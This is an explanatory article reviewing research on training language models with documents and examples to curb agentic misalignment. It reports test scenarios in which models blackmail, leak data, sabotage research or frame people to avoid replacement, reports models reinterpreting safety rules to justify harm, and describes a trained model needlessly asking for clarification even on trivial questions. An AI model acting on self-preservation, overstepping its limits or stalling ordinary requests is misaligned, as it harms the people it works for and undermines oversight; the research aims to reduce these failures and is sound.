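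Afterwards, the first model favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents acted like a prior, favoring one of two values that fit the cheese conversations equally well. The conversations also contributed, because models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

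The researchers then tried the method on a safety problem called agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and can do something harmful to prevent this, such as leaking confidential data. The documents explained why a model shouldn't put its own survival first. The examples were simple conversations of one question and one answer, quite unlike the tests.

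| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| examples that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents nor examples alone came close to the result of combining them. Qwen2.5 trained on both needed only about one-fortieth as many examples to match Qwen2.5 trained on examples alone. But enough examples can sometimes make up for the missing documents. When Li, Wichers and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 trained only on examples with reasoning almost caught up with Qwen3 trained on both. Both versions then had rates near zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

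The researchers also compared different ways to write a spec. They started with five rules and added either the reasons for each rule or many more detailed rules, keeping the two versions about the same length. Both additions reduced misalignment, but reasons did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20 percent to 12 percent with more detailed rules and to 2 percent with reasons.

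A reason can help with cases nobody thought to include. If the assistant is told that overseas invoices go to Review because of import tax, it has some basis for deciding where to send an invoice from a foreign company's domestic branch. A list of subrules helps only if one of them covers such branches.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on the same problem in Anthropic's models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22 percent of the time.

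The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Although these examples closely resembled the tests, its rate of giving in fell only to 15 percent.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as telling the model to operate transparently and oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only the responses. (Inoculation prompting, by contrast, keeps the added instruction during training.) The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on the best set of them reduced the rate to about 3 percent. The results were similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

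The reasons were part of the demonstrations, so this result does not clearly favor telling over showing. The model saw an assistant explain its choice, just as it had previously seen an assistant make one. The extra instructions could also have improved the assistant's conduct in the responses, as well as its reasoning. In one response that the researchers quote, the assistant discusses its obligations and also plans to document the problem, state its disagreement openly and go through proper channels.

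The researchers got a similar improvement from examples much less like the tests, in which a user describes their own ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of temptation scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

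The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution at hand. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19 percent, compared with about 1 percent when they included it. The rewriting probably improved both the advice and the reasons for it, so this experiment can't separate their effects either.

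Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another test, they presented the same information either as documents or as answers to a user's questions. Models remembered it better from the documents, but the results were closer on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, and mostly learn from conversations how to use those facts.

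### Does the effect last?

After learning from documents and examples, a model may go through much more training, for example in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether what a model learns from documents lasts through such training. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose good actions, one on a similar number about fictional AIs that chose bad actions, and one on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

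On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the version that had read about good AIs did best and the version that had read about bad AIs did worst, as expected. On most tests in ordinary conversation, these two versions behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version that had read about neither. On one conversation test, the version that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

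A later research update from Google DeepMind was more encouraging. The researchers adapted the methods of Li, Wichers and colleagues and of Kutasov and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. They used documents that described Gemini as having certain good traits, along with conversations in which it showed those traits. They tested it in four kinds of unfamiliar situation. In one, another model played a therapy client with delusions and tried to get Gemini to agree with the delusions.

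Training on the conversations improved results on all four tests. Training on the documents helped on most of them, often adding to the effect of the conversations, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Early models could list the desired traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

The conversations also caused problems. To teach the model when to check with the user, the researchers wrote examples of it asking for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples lacked near misses, such as clear requests with direct answers. The researchers now search their training data for patterns that are too common, and mix in ordinary conversations.

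The studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results:

| Study | Subject of the documents | Training afterwards | Effect in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | a spec and its reasons | conversations that follow the spec | large improvement |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | conversations, then reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm | improvement that lasted |
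| Google DeepMind | Gemini's intended traits | ordinary conversations, with or without ones showing the traits | improvement on most tests |
| OpenAI | fictional AIs choosing well or badly | reasoning tasks, no safety training | no clear difference between good and bad AIs |

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words) and Li, Wichers and colleagues used 41 million. OpenAI's documents also gave reasons, explaining why the AI had avoided the alternative. But they were about fictional AIs in particular scenarios, while the documents in the other studies mostly described how the model itself should behave.

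OpenAI's model also had no later examples of the intended behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents had much less effect without such examples, which fits OpenAI's result. However, Kutasov and colleagues got some benefit from stories followed only by ordinary conversations, so matching examples aren't always necessary.

The kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results, may matter as well. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded their models for avoiding harm, which encouraged the same behavior as the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, which did not encourage the model to keep what it had learned about good conduct. A more direct test would be to train a model on its own spec and on matching examples, then put it through OpenAI's reasoning training. OpenAI lists knowledge of a spec among the alternatives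 it has not yet tried.
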